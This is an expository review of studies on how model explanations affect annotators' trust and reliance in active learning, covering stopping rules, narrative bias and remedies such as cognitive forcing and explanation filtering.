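Other experiments have found that explanations increase reliance whether or not the model is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Lai and Tan in which people had to detect deception with the help of a model. The model was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. Explanations led people to accept more of its predictions, both correct and incorrect. Their accuracy improved, but as with the lay people who judged moles, this was because the model was usually right, and any display that made people follow it more often would have helped.

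*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for answers written by language models. Explanations increased people's reliance on those answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when people noticed them, but noticing a contradiction takes less knowledge than recognizing a wrong answer. Clickable links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, but feature bars offer nothing comparable.

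These findings conflict with the trust ratings in the income experiment less than they seem to. The studies of reliance measured what people did with individual answers from a finished system, while Ghai and colleagues asked people to judge two models of very different quality as a whole. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction when discussing an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, in which local explanations helped people recognize an unfair model by exposing individual decisions that used unfair features. Explanations seem to help people more in telling a bad model from a good one than in telling a bad prediction from a good one.

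People's stated trust may also differ from how they act. Zhang and colleagues measured only behavior, because earlier work suggested that self-reported trust predicts behavior poorly. The calibration result in the income experiment comes entirely from self-reports, and no worker had to act on them. A stricter test would ask annotators whether to stop labeling, or whether to release the model, and pay a bonus for the right decision.

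Teso and colleagues think explanations are better suited to withdrawing trust than to establishing it. One prediction that rests on an absurd reason shows that a model has a fault, but 20 sensible explanations cannot rule out a fault that would appear in the next case. The trust scores fit this view when the labels-only group is the baseline, since explanations lowered trust in the early model by 0.72 points and left trust in the late model unchanged. When the prediction-only group is the baseline, trust was 0.38 points lower for the early model but 0.28 points higher for the late one, so explanations may also have given some people grounds for confidence.

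Uncertainty sampling is another reason to be cautious about establishing trust. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes how the successive explanations an annotator sees build up a "narrative" about the model. The program selects the examples for that narrative. If the model is confidently wrong about farmers, for instance, uncertainty sampling will rarely select a farmer, and the annotator may never see the explanation that would reveal the error.

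### Trust over a long labeling project

An annotator who works with a model for weeks forms an opinion of it long before training ends. Early distrust may linger, as Nourani, King and Ragan found it did among knowledgeable people.

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested how much the order of errors matters when people can correct a model's explanations. They showed participants blurred photographs that each contained a face, with a box around the area that had supposedly led a classifier to detect it. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide exactly when errors appeared.

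In the first experiment, 359 people checked the same 40 images, and the box was correct on 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

The order made little difference. People's corrections were about equally accurate in all groups, with an average overlap of 0.75 to 0.76 between the participant's box and the true position of the face. The clearest effect was on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. There, people who had seen the most errors at the start left less overlap between their own box and the model's (0.19) than the other two groups did (0.24). Perfect corrections would have left an overlap of 0.125, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face's area. Early errors therefore made people somewhat more willing to overrule the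 model when they could not see the answer clearly.

Trust ratings barely differed. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.06 for the improving model, 3.11 for the constant one and 3.13 for the declining one (p = 0.91). Pesenti and colleagues welcome this result because it suggests that order does not bias trust. It is also a little worrying for active learning, because people trusted the improving and declining models equally even though the improving one was right twice as often by the end. They may have been rating the whole session, in which both models were right 60% of the time. An annotator deciding whether to stop labeling needs to judge the model as it is now, and an opinion averaged over its whole history would lag behind its current performance.

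The second experiment, with 354 people, divided the work into two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, the boxes were correct on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model was supposedly updated with users' feedback. In the second session, everyone saw the same images and boxes, and the boxes were correct on 60% of the images.

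In the first session, people's behavior closely followed the model's quality, and their average overlap with the model's boxes was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three groups. In the second session, the overlap was between 0.61 and 0.63 in every group. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. If so, announcing updates could help prevent early distrust from lingering. No group saw the change without an announcement, so the experiment cannot confirm that the announcement was responsible.

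The three groups also reported similar trust, with averages from 3.34 to 3.43 (p = 0.82). Participants answered the trust questions after each session, but the paper does not say which session these averages come from. If they come from the second, they fit the idea of a reset. If they come from the first, people gave similar ratings to a model that was right on 40% of images and one that was right on 80%, which would suggest that self-reported trust is a very poor measure.

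Almost everyone can find a face in a photograph, so participants in these experiments did not really differ in task knowledge. They could see when the model was wrong, which is why their behavior could follow its quality so closely. Annotators who cannot recognize errors lack that evidence, and their first impressions might last longer. Every participant saw the boxes, so the experiments cannot show whether explanations made trust more or less stable.

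Giving feedback may also lower trust. Pesenti and colleagues adapted their task from *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). They report that people in that experiment who could correct the model trusted it less and thought it less accurate, and that the order of good and bad sessions did not affect their trust. Looking for something to correct may have lowered trust by drawing attention to the model's faults.

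Workers in the explanation condition of the income experiment rated each explanation and could comment on it, so they had more to criticize than the others. This might account for part of their low trust in the early model, but it cannot easily account for the rise in trust, since they rated and commented on the late model's explanations too. The lower trust that Honeycutt and colleagues observed would, however, be a problem when a model nears completion. If giving feedback makes people distrust even a good model, the annotators who have done most to improve it may be the slowest to accept that it works.

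## Can explanations show that a model is immature?

Workers who saw explanations trusted the late model more than the early one, and Ghai and colleagues inferred that explanations could also help annotators decide when to stop labeling. Their experiment did not test this, because nobody had to decide whether either model needed more labels. The bars in the explanations may still show signs of immaturity that an attentive annotator could use.

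### Signs in the bar chart

A half-trained model's chart may show implausibly large or small weights, have bars that point in the wrong direction, or lack a bar for an important fact. The bar for the same fact may also change length between queries. This is the most direct sign of immaturity, because annotators can notice it without knowing about incomes. The bar for a given job should be the same length for everyone who has that job, so a change in length means that the latest labels have changed the coefficient.

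These jumps shrink as labels accumulate. Suppose a model has been trained on ten managers, six of them with high incomes, and ignore all other features. The bars show the logarithm of the odds, so the weight is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. An eleventh manager with a low income cuts it to ln(6/5), or about 0.18. With 100 managers, 60 of them with high incomes, the same label would cut the weight only from 0.41 to 0.38.

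The other signs depend on task knowledge, and even a knowledgeable annotator can misread them. Each coefficient describes a feature's effect when the other features stay the same, so a mature model may give education a small or even negative weight if occupation already accounts for most of its effect. A weight can also look wrong when the model has learned the data well. One worker was "not sure why females would be rated negatively", but women in these 1990s records had high incomes less often than men. It is fair to question whether the model should use sex at all, but the comment does not show that the model needs more labels.

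### What workers wrote about the explanations

Workers left 258 comments on the 480 explanations they saw. Ghai and colleagues excluded 45% of the comments as uninformative, for example because they only expressed agreement, and sorted the other 142 by type.

| What the comment was about | Number | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a feature's weight | 81 | Marital status should count for less |
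| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its direction | 28 | Divorce should not raise the prediction |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 | Occupation should rank above marital status |
| Combining features | 10 | Working hours matter less in farming |
| How the bars lead to the prediction | 6 | The bars point one way and the prediction goes the other |
| Changes in the explanations | 5 | The weight for the same job keeps jumping |

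Most of these comments criticized a weight or its direction, so workers did look for such faults. But only one participant asked for a feature that the chart did not show. Ghai and colleagues think people are more inclined to criticize features they can see than to recall absent ones. The chart also showed only the five most important features, so a missing bar did not necessarily mean that the model ignored that feature.

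Participants came closest to recognizing immaturity in the five comments about changing explanations. One saw the weights for the same job jump back and forth. Another, who had taught the late model first, noticed that the explanations got worse with the other model. Comments were optional, so more participants may have noticed such changes without mentioning them. But the screen showed one explanation at a time, so participants had to remember the earlier bars to notice a change. Ghai and colleagues suggest that future systems show how the model's logic has changed since earlier versions.

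The comment counts combine both models, so they don't show whether the early model received more criticism, as it should have if its faults were visible.

### Did the ratings identify bad explanations?

Workers also rated every explanation. The researchers averaged each of the 12 workers' ratings at each stage, separately for right and wrong predictions. Workers gave higher ratings to explanations of right predictions (F(1,11) = 14.38, p < 0.01). F measures the size of an effect relative to the variation expected from chance, so it is usually around 1 when there is no effect.

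Ghai and colleagues concluded that workers could distinguish the reasons behind right and wrong predictions. However, workers judged whether a prediction was correct and then rated its explanation on the same screen. People who think a prediction is wrong will probably also rate its explanation low. Since workers' judgments were right more often than not, this alone would produce higher ratings for the explanations of right predictions, even if they learned nothing from the bars.

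A fairer test compares explanations of predictions that workers judged the same way. When workers rejected a prediction, they rated its explanation somewhat higher if the model had been right (F(1,11) = 3.12, p = 0.10). This difference seemed larger for the late model (p = 0.07). The researchers found no difference for predictions that workers accepted. The ratings therefore added at most a little to the information in the labels.

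Ghai and colleagues also included the stage of training in their analysis and report that it had no effect on the ratings. If the early model's explanations had looked plainly worse, workers should have given them lower ratings on average. With twelve people, the analysis could have detected only a large difference, so there may have been a smaller one.

### Why the queries give a distorted picture

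The late models were right on about 80% of the held-back data, but an annotator would not have guessed this from the borderline cases that uncertainty sampling selects. A model with accurate probabilities gets only about half of these cases right, however mature it is, so an annotator can learn little about a model's maturity from the number of errors they see.

Disagreements could even make the model seem to be getting worse. In the labels-only condition, workers' answers matched the early model's on 55% of queries and the late model's on 48%, so workers who judged the models by how often they agreed with them would have preferred the early one. Workers who saw explanations trusted the late model more, which is some evidence that they used the bars and not just the disagreements.

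The queries can also make a model look better than it is, because uncertainty sampling rarely selects cases that the model gets confidently wrong. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this narrative bias.

They demonstrated it on an artificial dataset of 1,041 points. One hundred red points formed 25 small clusters on a grid, and 941 blue points filled the space between them. Uncertainty sampling chose 140 queries, mostly at the edges of red clusters the model had already found. The model classified points there well, but it still classified many undiscovered red clusters as blue.

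To measure the bias, Popordanoska and colleagues subtracted the model's F1 score on a test set from its F1 score on the queries. A positive result means that the queries made the model look better than it was. With uncertainty sampling, the bias averaged +0.34 over 100 queries on the artificial data. On the census records that Ghai and colleagues also used, it averaged −0.15, so the queries made the model look worse than it was.

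The census result was the more typical one. The queries understated the model's quality on 12 of the 15 real datasets and overstated it by at most 0.08 on the other three. The researchers then planted confident errors in each dataset by dividing it into 100 clusters, reversing the labels in ten of them, and giving those examples 25 times the usual weight. After that, the queries overstated quality on all 15. Many of the reported values are greater than 1, which is impossible for a difference between two ordinary F1 scores, so only their direction is informative. Narrative bias is thus a danger when a model has large blind spots, but the experiments do not show how often this happens in real projects. Popordanoska and colleagues expect such blind spots mainly where one class is rare or the data change over time.

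### Explaining the whole model

Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing the annotator a global explanation, which summarizes how the model behaves across all the data. After fitting the model to the labeled examples, their program trains a small decision tree to imitate it and turns the tree into a list of rules, usually 5 to 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in blood tests, is above 73. A doctor could quickly judge whether such a rule makes sense.

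The annotator looks for a wrong rule and supplies a counterexample. The program adds the counterexample to the labeled set, refits the model and writes new rules. The annotator, rather than the program, chooses the examples because a model with a blind spot would keep querying the wrong places even if it displayed global explanations.

On the artificial data, this method reached an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty sampling. On the census data, it scored slightly lower than uncertainty sampling, at 0.64 compared with 0.67. Finding blind spots seems to help most when a model has serious blind spots.

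These experiments used a simulated supervisor instead of a person. It knew all the correct labels and chose the worst rule about 90% of the time, although the results held up fairly well when the researchers made it less attentive. The supervisor looked specifically for mistakes, so the model often scored zero on the chosen examples and the bias measure was strongly negative by design. The results show that the simulated supervisor could use the rules to find errors, but not that a person who reads the rules will form an accurate opinion of the model.

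Global explanations also have drawbacks. Thirty rules take much longer to read than five bars, and the tree only approximates the model, so a wrong rule may be an error in the tree rather than in the model. Ghai and colleagues doubted whether people without AI experience would find a global explanation as easy to understand as a local one.

A compromise is to show local explanations for a better selection of cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed a procedure for this along with the explanation method LIME. The program explains every case in a collection and gives higher importance scores to features that matter in many explanations. It first picks the case whose explanation covers the features with the highest total importance, then keeps adding the case that contributes the most importance not yet covered, until it has as many cases as the person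 is willing to read. An active learning program could show such a selection from time to time, separately from its queries.

### Can people recognize a faulty model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their procedure on two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned to rely on accidental clues such as authors' names. The second was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of these clues. Anyone choosing by accuracy on held-back posts from the same newsgroups would have picked the first classifier, which scored 94.0% against the second's 88.6%. But the second did better on web pages about religion from elsewhere, scoring 69.0% against the first's 57.3%.

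People recruited on Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. They then said which classifier would work better in the real world. Each condition had 100 participants. They were generally good at picking the better classifier, and did better when the coverage procedure chose the posts than when the posts were drawn at random.

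The participants needed only basic knowledge of religion to see that an author's name is a poor reason for a classification. They could also compare two models. An annotator usually sees only one, but a program could show the model's current explanations next to those it gave 50 labels earlier.

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognize snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered again.

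| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped the students find the fault. But everyone answered the same questions twice, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the drop in trust in the table could reflect suspicion of any classifier rather than better judgment. And 17 of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier after seeing only its predictions.

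Later experiments were less encouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) examined four faults in image classifiers: backgrounds that gave away the label, wrong labels in the training data, trained weights replaced with random ones, and test images unlike the training images. Explanations that highlight parts of the image could reveal the background fault, but they could not reliably distinguish mislabeled training examples from normal ones. This suggests that they would not expose labels an annotator had wrongly accepted.

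Random weights are the most relevant fault here, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. One family of explanation methods produced much the same pictures whether or not the network's upper layers had learned anything. The bars in the income experiment avoid this problem because they are the actual terms in the model's sum. Adebayo and colleagues found that the 54 participants in their study failed to identify defective models from the explanations and relied mainly on the predictions.

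A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), points out that the earlier tests assumed the false clue was known in advance. The explanation methods it tested were ineffective at the harder task of finding a clue that nobody suspects, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. An annotator judging whether a model is ready faces this harder task, since they may have no particular fault to look for.

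More detail can also make errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports four experiments with several thousand participants, some of whom saw the workings of a model that predicted apartment prices. These participants were less likely to correct the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that information overload led them to overlook what was odd about the apartment. When the researchers reanalyzed their first two experiments, the version that displayed the most information had the worst results. But the participants were judging single predictions, and an explanation that distracts from an unusual case might still help someone assess the model as a whole.

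Newer systems explain predictions through concepts that people can name, and let users remove the ones that should not matter. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked such concepts as spurious in six sessions, each covering four image tasks. The students had instructions to look for bad concepts, so the sessions did not test whether they would have suspected a fault unprompted.

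The studies that favor explanations all involved a model with one conspicuous systematic error. A model trained on too few labels may instead have many weights that are each somewhat wrong. None of these studies tested whether people could recognize that.

### Stopping without explanations

Ghai and colleagues could easily watch for accuracy on held-back data to level off, because they had correct answers for about 12,000 such records. A real project would have to pay for those labels. With 200 test cases, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the last 20 training labels helped. Even that test set would take about as many labels as the late model needed for its training.

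*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2014) avoids this cost by checking whether the model's predictions have stopped changing. Before training starts, the program draws a random "stop set" of 2,000 examples, which need no labels. After each batch of new labels, it refits the model, predicts a label for every example in the stop set, and compares these predictions with the previous model's.

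Simple percentage agreement would be misleading because two models that almost always predict "low" will agree often by chance. The program therefore calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both models predict "low" for 80% of people and "high" for 20%, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. If they actually agree on 99%, kappa is (0.99 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.97. The program averages kappa over the last three pairs of successive models, in case one pair agrees by luck, and stops when the average is above 0.99. In this example, two models could differ on at most 6 of the 2,000 people for their kappa to be above 0.99.

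Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker tested the rule on eleven text tasks, including spam filtering and recognizing protein names. On average, it stopped after 2,152 labels with an F1 score of 81.70 out of 100, while models trained on all the data used 28,509 labels and scored 81.27. On some tasks, stopping early lowered the score. For recognizing DNA names, the rule stopped at 4,020 labels with a score of 82.40, while training on all 67,220 labels gave 84.31.

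Some other stopping rules failed badly. One rule, which stops training when the model's confidence keeps falling, stopped after an average of 181 labels on a set of newsgroup tasks, with a score of only 18.06. On a spam dataset, the same rule didn't stop training until all 56,000 examples were labeled.

*Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2015) also gives a mathematical reason to trust stable predictions. It proves that if kappa between two models exceeds a threshold T, their F1 scores differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T. With T = 0.99, the limit is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit applies to each pair of models, so small changes could still add up over many rounds.

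*Stopping Active Learning based on Predicted Change of F Measure* (2019) cites a finding that stopping rules based on unlabeled examples are more effective than those based on labeled ones. According to *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022), the stop set works best when it is a random, unbiased sample. The queried examples and the remaining pool both become biased as training proceeds, so an annotator who judges a model by its queries is relying on a biased sample.

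Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker acknowledge that stable predictions can still be wrong. In the artificial data with red clusters, successive models could make nearly identical predictions while labelling the undiscovered clusters blue, and the rule might end training before most of them were found. Annotators who defer to the model could cause a similar problem, because its predictions may stabilize before it has learned the task. The tests used labels that came with the datasets, so they could not show this effect.

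### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Explanations could reveal when a model gets the right answer from the wrong features, a fault that measures of accuracy and stability do not detect. Teso and Kersting designed their method partly to correct such cases, whereas in ordinary active learning the annotator confirms the label and the program moves on. Teso and colleagues give the example of a watermark that happens to appear on pictures of one class. A model that relies on the watermark can score well on held-back pictures that also have it, and its predictions can be stable. An explanation that highlights the watermark would show that the model is not ready and that more labels of the same kind would not help.

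This only works if annotators examine the reasons for answers they already agree with, but people seem to look for faults in reasoning mainly when they doubt the conclusion. The workers' ratings did not reflect the errors they had accepted, and the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking study looked at the screen less when they agreed with the model.

A separate check at the end of training might direct annotators' attention better. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that a program could normally choose its own queries and switch to a global explanation when new labels have little effect. Predictions stabilize at roughly the same point, which is when Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's rule would end training. The program could then ask someone who knows the task to check the explanation for a bad rule, instead of stopping automatically. If the person finds one, a counterexample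 will probably improve the model more than another borderline case would.

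## How can annotators with little task knowledge be protected?

By the time a knowledgeable person checks a model at the end of training, the wrong labels that other annotators accepted are already in the training set. To prevent this, a project can change what annotators see, train them better, or change how much the program relies on their answers. In live active learning, researchers have compared only the simplest option, leaving out the explanation or the prediction. They have tried most of the others with finished or simulated models, and some not at all.

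### What explanations cost annotators

Many remedies require annotators to do more on each query, and workers in the income experiment already found the explanations demanding. After teaching each model, they rated the task's mental demands and their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Satisfaction, early model | Satisfaction, late model | Workload, early model | Workload, late model |
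|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels-only | 4.23 | 4.18 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Prediction-only | 3.69 | 3.63 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| Explanation | 3.31 | 3.35 | 3.00 | 3.14 |

Satisfaction was about 0.9 points lower in the explanation group than in the labels-only group. Ghai and colleagues found that this effect depended on need for cognition (coefficient 0.54, standard error 0.26, p = 0.05), and concluded that explanations reduced satisfaction only among people with a low need for cognition. More probably, explanations reduced everyone's satisfaction to some extent, but reduced it more in the half of participants with the lower need for cognition. If the upper half had lost nothing, the lower half would have lost about 1.8 points. With a coefficient of 0.54, the two halves would then have to differ by more than three points in need for cognition, which is unlikely if the researchers also scored it from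 1 to 5.

Workload was also about 0.9 points higher with explanations, and this effect depended on AI experience (coefficient 1.30, standard error 0.59, p = 0.04). About 70% of the workers had some AI experience, so the averages fit an increase of 1.3 points among them and none among the rest. Ghai and colleagues suggest that experienced workers examined the explanations more carefully. If so, part of the workload came from checking that protects against errors, and a design that removed this effort might also remove the protection. But the first version of the paper reported the opposite difference in workload, so the result needs to be replicated.

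Workers with a low need for cognition generally reported a higher workload than the others, except in the prediction-only condition, where they only had to accept or reject an answer. Ghai and colleagues therefore suggest that predictions without explanations may suit these workers best. That would make their work easier but not necessarily more accurate, since accepting an answer takes the least effort.

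A low need for cognition differs from low task knowledge, because someone can enjoy hard problems and know nothing about incomes. However, workers with low practice scores were also less satisfied with the task (p = 0.01), so a demanding remedy aimed at them would burden people who already liked the work less.

### Answering before seeing the model

One way to protect annotators with little task knowledge is to have them label each example before the program shows its prediction and explanation. They can then change the label. The prediction cannot anchor their first label, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

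Psychologists and designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgment and make people think. They come from medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In their experiment with 199 participants, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and participants with a high need for cognition benefited more on average.

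That is a problem for labeling, where people may answer hundreds of queries in a row. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes work may put up with such friction, while users of routine tools typically abandon systems that demand effort. Paid annotators can't easily abandon the system, but they can type a careless first answer to see the model's prediction.

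Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the dermatology study, final accuracy was practically the same whether people answered before or after seeing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had every participant answer first, and overreliance was still common. When their trust was high, doctors gave up their own diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI in 26% of the cases where they could have done so.

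These results are about final answers, but an active learning program could store as the label the answer an annotator gives before seeing the model's prediction. The prediction then couldn't lead the annotator to agree wrongly on that query. Annotators who know little would still make mistakes, but fewer of those mistakes would repeat the model's errors, which do the most damage in training. If an annotator changed their answer after seeing the model's explanation, the program could send the case to someone else.

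Ghai and colleagues proposed asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model's, but nobody seems to have tested this in active learning. The main drawback is that annotators must answer every query twice. The protection might also weaken over time, because annotators could learn from the explanations how the model tends to label and use that in their first answers to later queries.

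### Showing reasons without the prediction

Ghai and colleagues also proposed giving a partial explanation that does not reveal the model's answer, such as a few of the model's most important features. The annotator would learn what to look at but have no answer to copy.

A few bars can still suggest an answer, which may differ from the model's. In the invented income case, an annotator who saw only the bars for occupation and education would probably lean toward high income, but the model predicted the opposite. Listing the features without their direction would avoid this.

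Such a list might help people who consider too few facts. In the income experiment, workers who saw only predictions commented mostly on the person's job, while those who saw explanations commented on a wider range of features. Ghai and colleagues therefore advise against showing fewer than five features, since people rarely think of those that are missing. But a list that includes marital status doesn't show an annotator whether being married makes a high income more or less likely. People with little task knowledge would also need a reference document.

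The nearest test in labeling is Rosenthal and Dey's questionnaire, in which context such as keywords improved accuracy, although no model was learning from the answers. The more recent *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) uses a similar name for its remedy but tested something different. Participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, part of an explanation, or all of it. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

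Everyone in that study saw the suggestion, so it can't show what happens when a program hides the answer. The tasks were also unusually easy to check. A person can add up the distances along a suggested path and compare the total with another path's, but can't check a stranger's predicted income this way. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Feature bars for an income prediction don't meet that condition, so neither a partial nor a full set is likely to work as well as a marked path.

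### Withholding poor explanations

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose that a model should withhold any answer it cannot explain well. Their program, REX, scores the quality of each explanation. If the score is below a threshold, REX withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person decides alone. In active learning, the annotator would then see an ordinary labels-only query.

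REX learns the score from explanations that people have rated as good or poor. Its inputs are the importance of each feature and two automatic measurements, faithfulness (whether the features in the explanation drive the prediction) and stability (whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree). Raters can also mark individual features that seem wrong. REX then creates slightly altered copies of the explanation as extra training data, so it needs fewer ratings.

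To test REX, Stradiotti and colleagues collected ratings of 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates a soccer shot's chance of scoring. Five people with some knowledge of soccer rated each explanation. REX ranked a good explanation above a poor one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by the model's confidence did no better than guessing (46%), so hiding only the least confident predictions would not have removed the explanations that people disliked.

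REX scored 94% on the census data from the income experiment, but the ratings there were simulated. The researchers wrote rules for which features should matter and counted an explanation as poor if it broke the rules or scored low on faithfulness or stability. REX received the faithfulness and stability scores as inputs, so part of its task was to work out a threshold for scores it already had. The 64% score is a better guide to how REX would do with real annotators.

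Stradiotti and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions with REX, and there is reason to doubt that it would stop them from accepting wrong predictions. A filter trained on people's ratings removes explanations that people find unconvincing, but the dangerous explanations are convincing ones for wrong predictions. When workers in the income experiment accepted a prediction, they rated its explanation similarly whether the prediction was right or wrong, so a filter trained on those ratings would have kept the harmful explanations. Ratings from people who know the task well might work better.

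The filter could do some harm, because REX would hide many of the odd-looking charts that probably helped workers recognize that the early model was not ready. REX also needs ratings before it can start, and an immature model's explanations change as it learns, so early ratings may soon be out of date.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's system adapts to how much the user trusts it. When trust is low, it adds reasons for its answer. When trust is high, it either makes the user wait ten seconds before deciding or adds a counter-explanation, which gives one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

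The study tested this on lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each group. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The system treated ratings below 5 as low trust and ratings above 8 as high trust. In most of the experiments, the AI was simulated so the researchers could control how often it was right.

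Showing people counter-explanations when their trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final answers by 8% to 20%. The counter-explanations helped less when the system showed them on every problem, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A ten-second pause also reduced overreliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

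Lay people who worked with a real language model, LLaMA 3.1, also did better when it adapted to their trust. The figures in the table and those above cover only problems where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: rejected a correct answer from the model | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: accepted a wrong answer from the model | 56.4% | 42.4% |
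| Low or high trust: final answer was right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but the method would be hard to use in active learning. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which gave them a reason to adjust their trust. Annotators in active learning can't get this feedback, because they are the ones supplying the answers. Asking for a trust rating also adds a step to each query. The researchers tried five methods of inferring trust from people's behavior instead, but the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings.

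A more serious problem is that the system would often react the wrong way to an immature model. In the income experiment, workers who saw explanations rightly gave the early models low trust ratings, yet they agreed with those models more often than the other groups did. A system that responded to their low trust would have given them more reasons to accept the predictions. Srinivasan and Thomason recognize part of this problem and suggest comparing people's trust with how good the AI is.

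An active learning program could base the choice on the model's maturity. While the model is immature, the screen could show the evidence against each prediction first. In the invented income example, it would list occupation, education and age as reasons to doubt the answer "below $80,000". This would be simple to build, but nobody has tested whether it helps people with little task knowledge or just makes them reject more predictions at random.

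The pause is easier to transfer, but the income experiment gives little reason to expect it to help much. Ghai and colleagues made workers in every condition spend at least ten seconds on each query, and the low-knowledge workers still seemed to accept more errors when they saw explanations. An occasional pause when trust is high may work better than a delay that people come to expect.

### Training annotators

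The remedies so far don't increase annotators' knowledge, but training could. Every worker in the income experiment had the reference document and the practice cases, so the experiment can't show how much this training helped. The training did not remove the difference between workers with high and low practice scores.

Better training could raise accuracy on this task only up to a limit. Even the research team member who knew the data well got a quarter of the answers wrong, probably because two people with the same census details can have different incomes.

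The practice cases taught workers to judge incomes, but rejecting a model's wrong prediction may be a separate skill. A project could let people practice on predictions with explanations, include plenty of wrong ones, and reveal the answer each time. It could also explain the base chance, which confused some workers. But people who see many errors in training may distrust the model after it improves, as knowledgeable participants did in Nourani, King and Ragan's study.

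Practice cases need known answers, which are scarce when active learning begins. The early income models started with only two labels, and 20 practice cases need ten times as many. A project can use the same cases to train every annotator and the first model. Adding these 20 labels to the original two should also help the model make fewer errors that annotators might accept.

### Deciding by practice score

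If explanations help annotators with high practice scores and mislead those with low scores, a program could show explanations only to annotators above a cutoff. The others would see only the example, with or without the model's prediction. Ghai and colleagues recommend tailoring explanations to the annotator, including whether to show them, but they did not test assigning explanations by practice score.

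A score on 20 practice cases would make an unreliable cutoff. An annotator with a long-run accuracy of 60% would match or beat one with 70% in about three out of ten such tests, or about one in ten if the tests had 80 cases. But most people placed on the wrong side of the cutoff would be close to it, and explanations seemed to make little difference to workers with average scores. The greater risk is that task knowledge doesn't actually change the effect of explanations, in which case the rule would withhold them from half the annotators for no benefit.

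Practice scores could also determine how much each annotator's labels count. Suppose two annotators label the same case, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 60%. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and the annotators' errors are independent, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy a is the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

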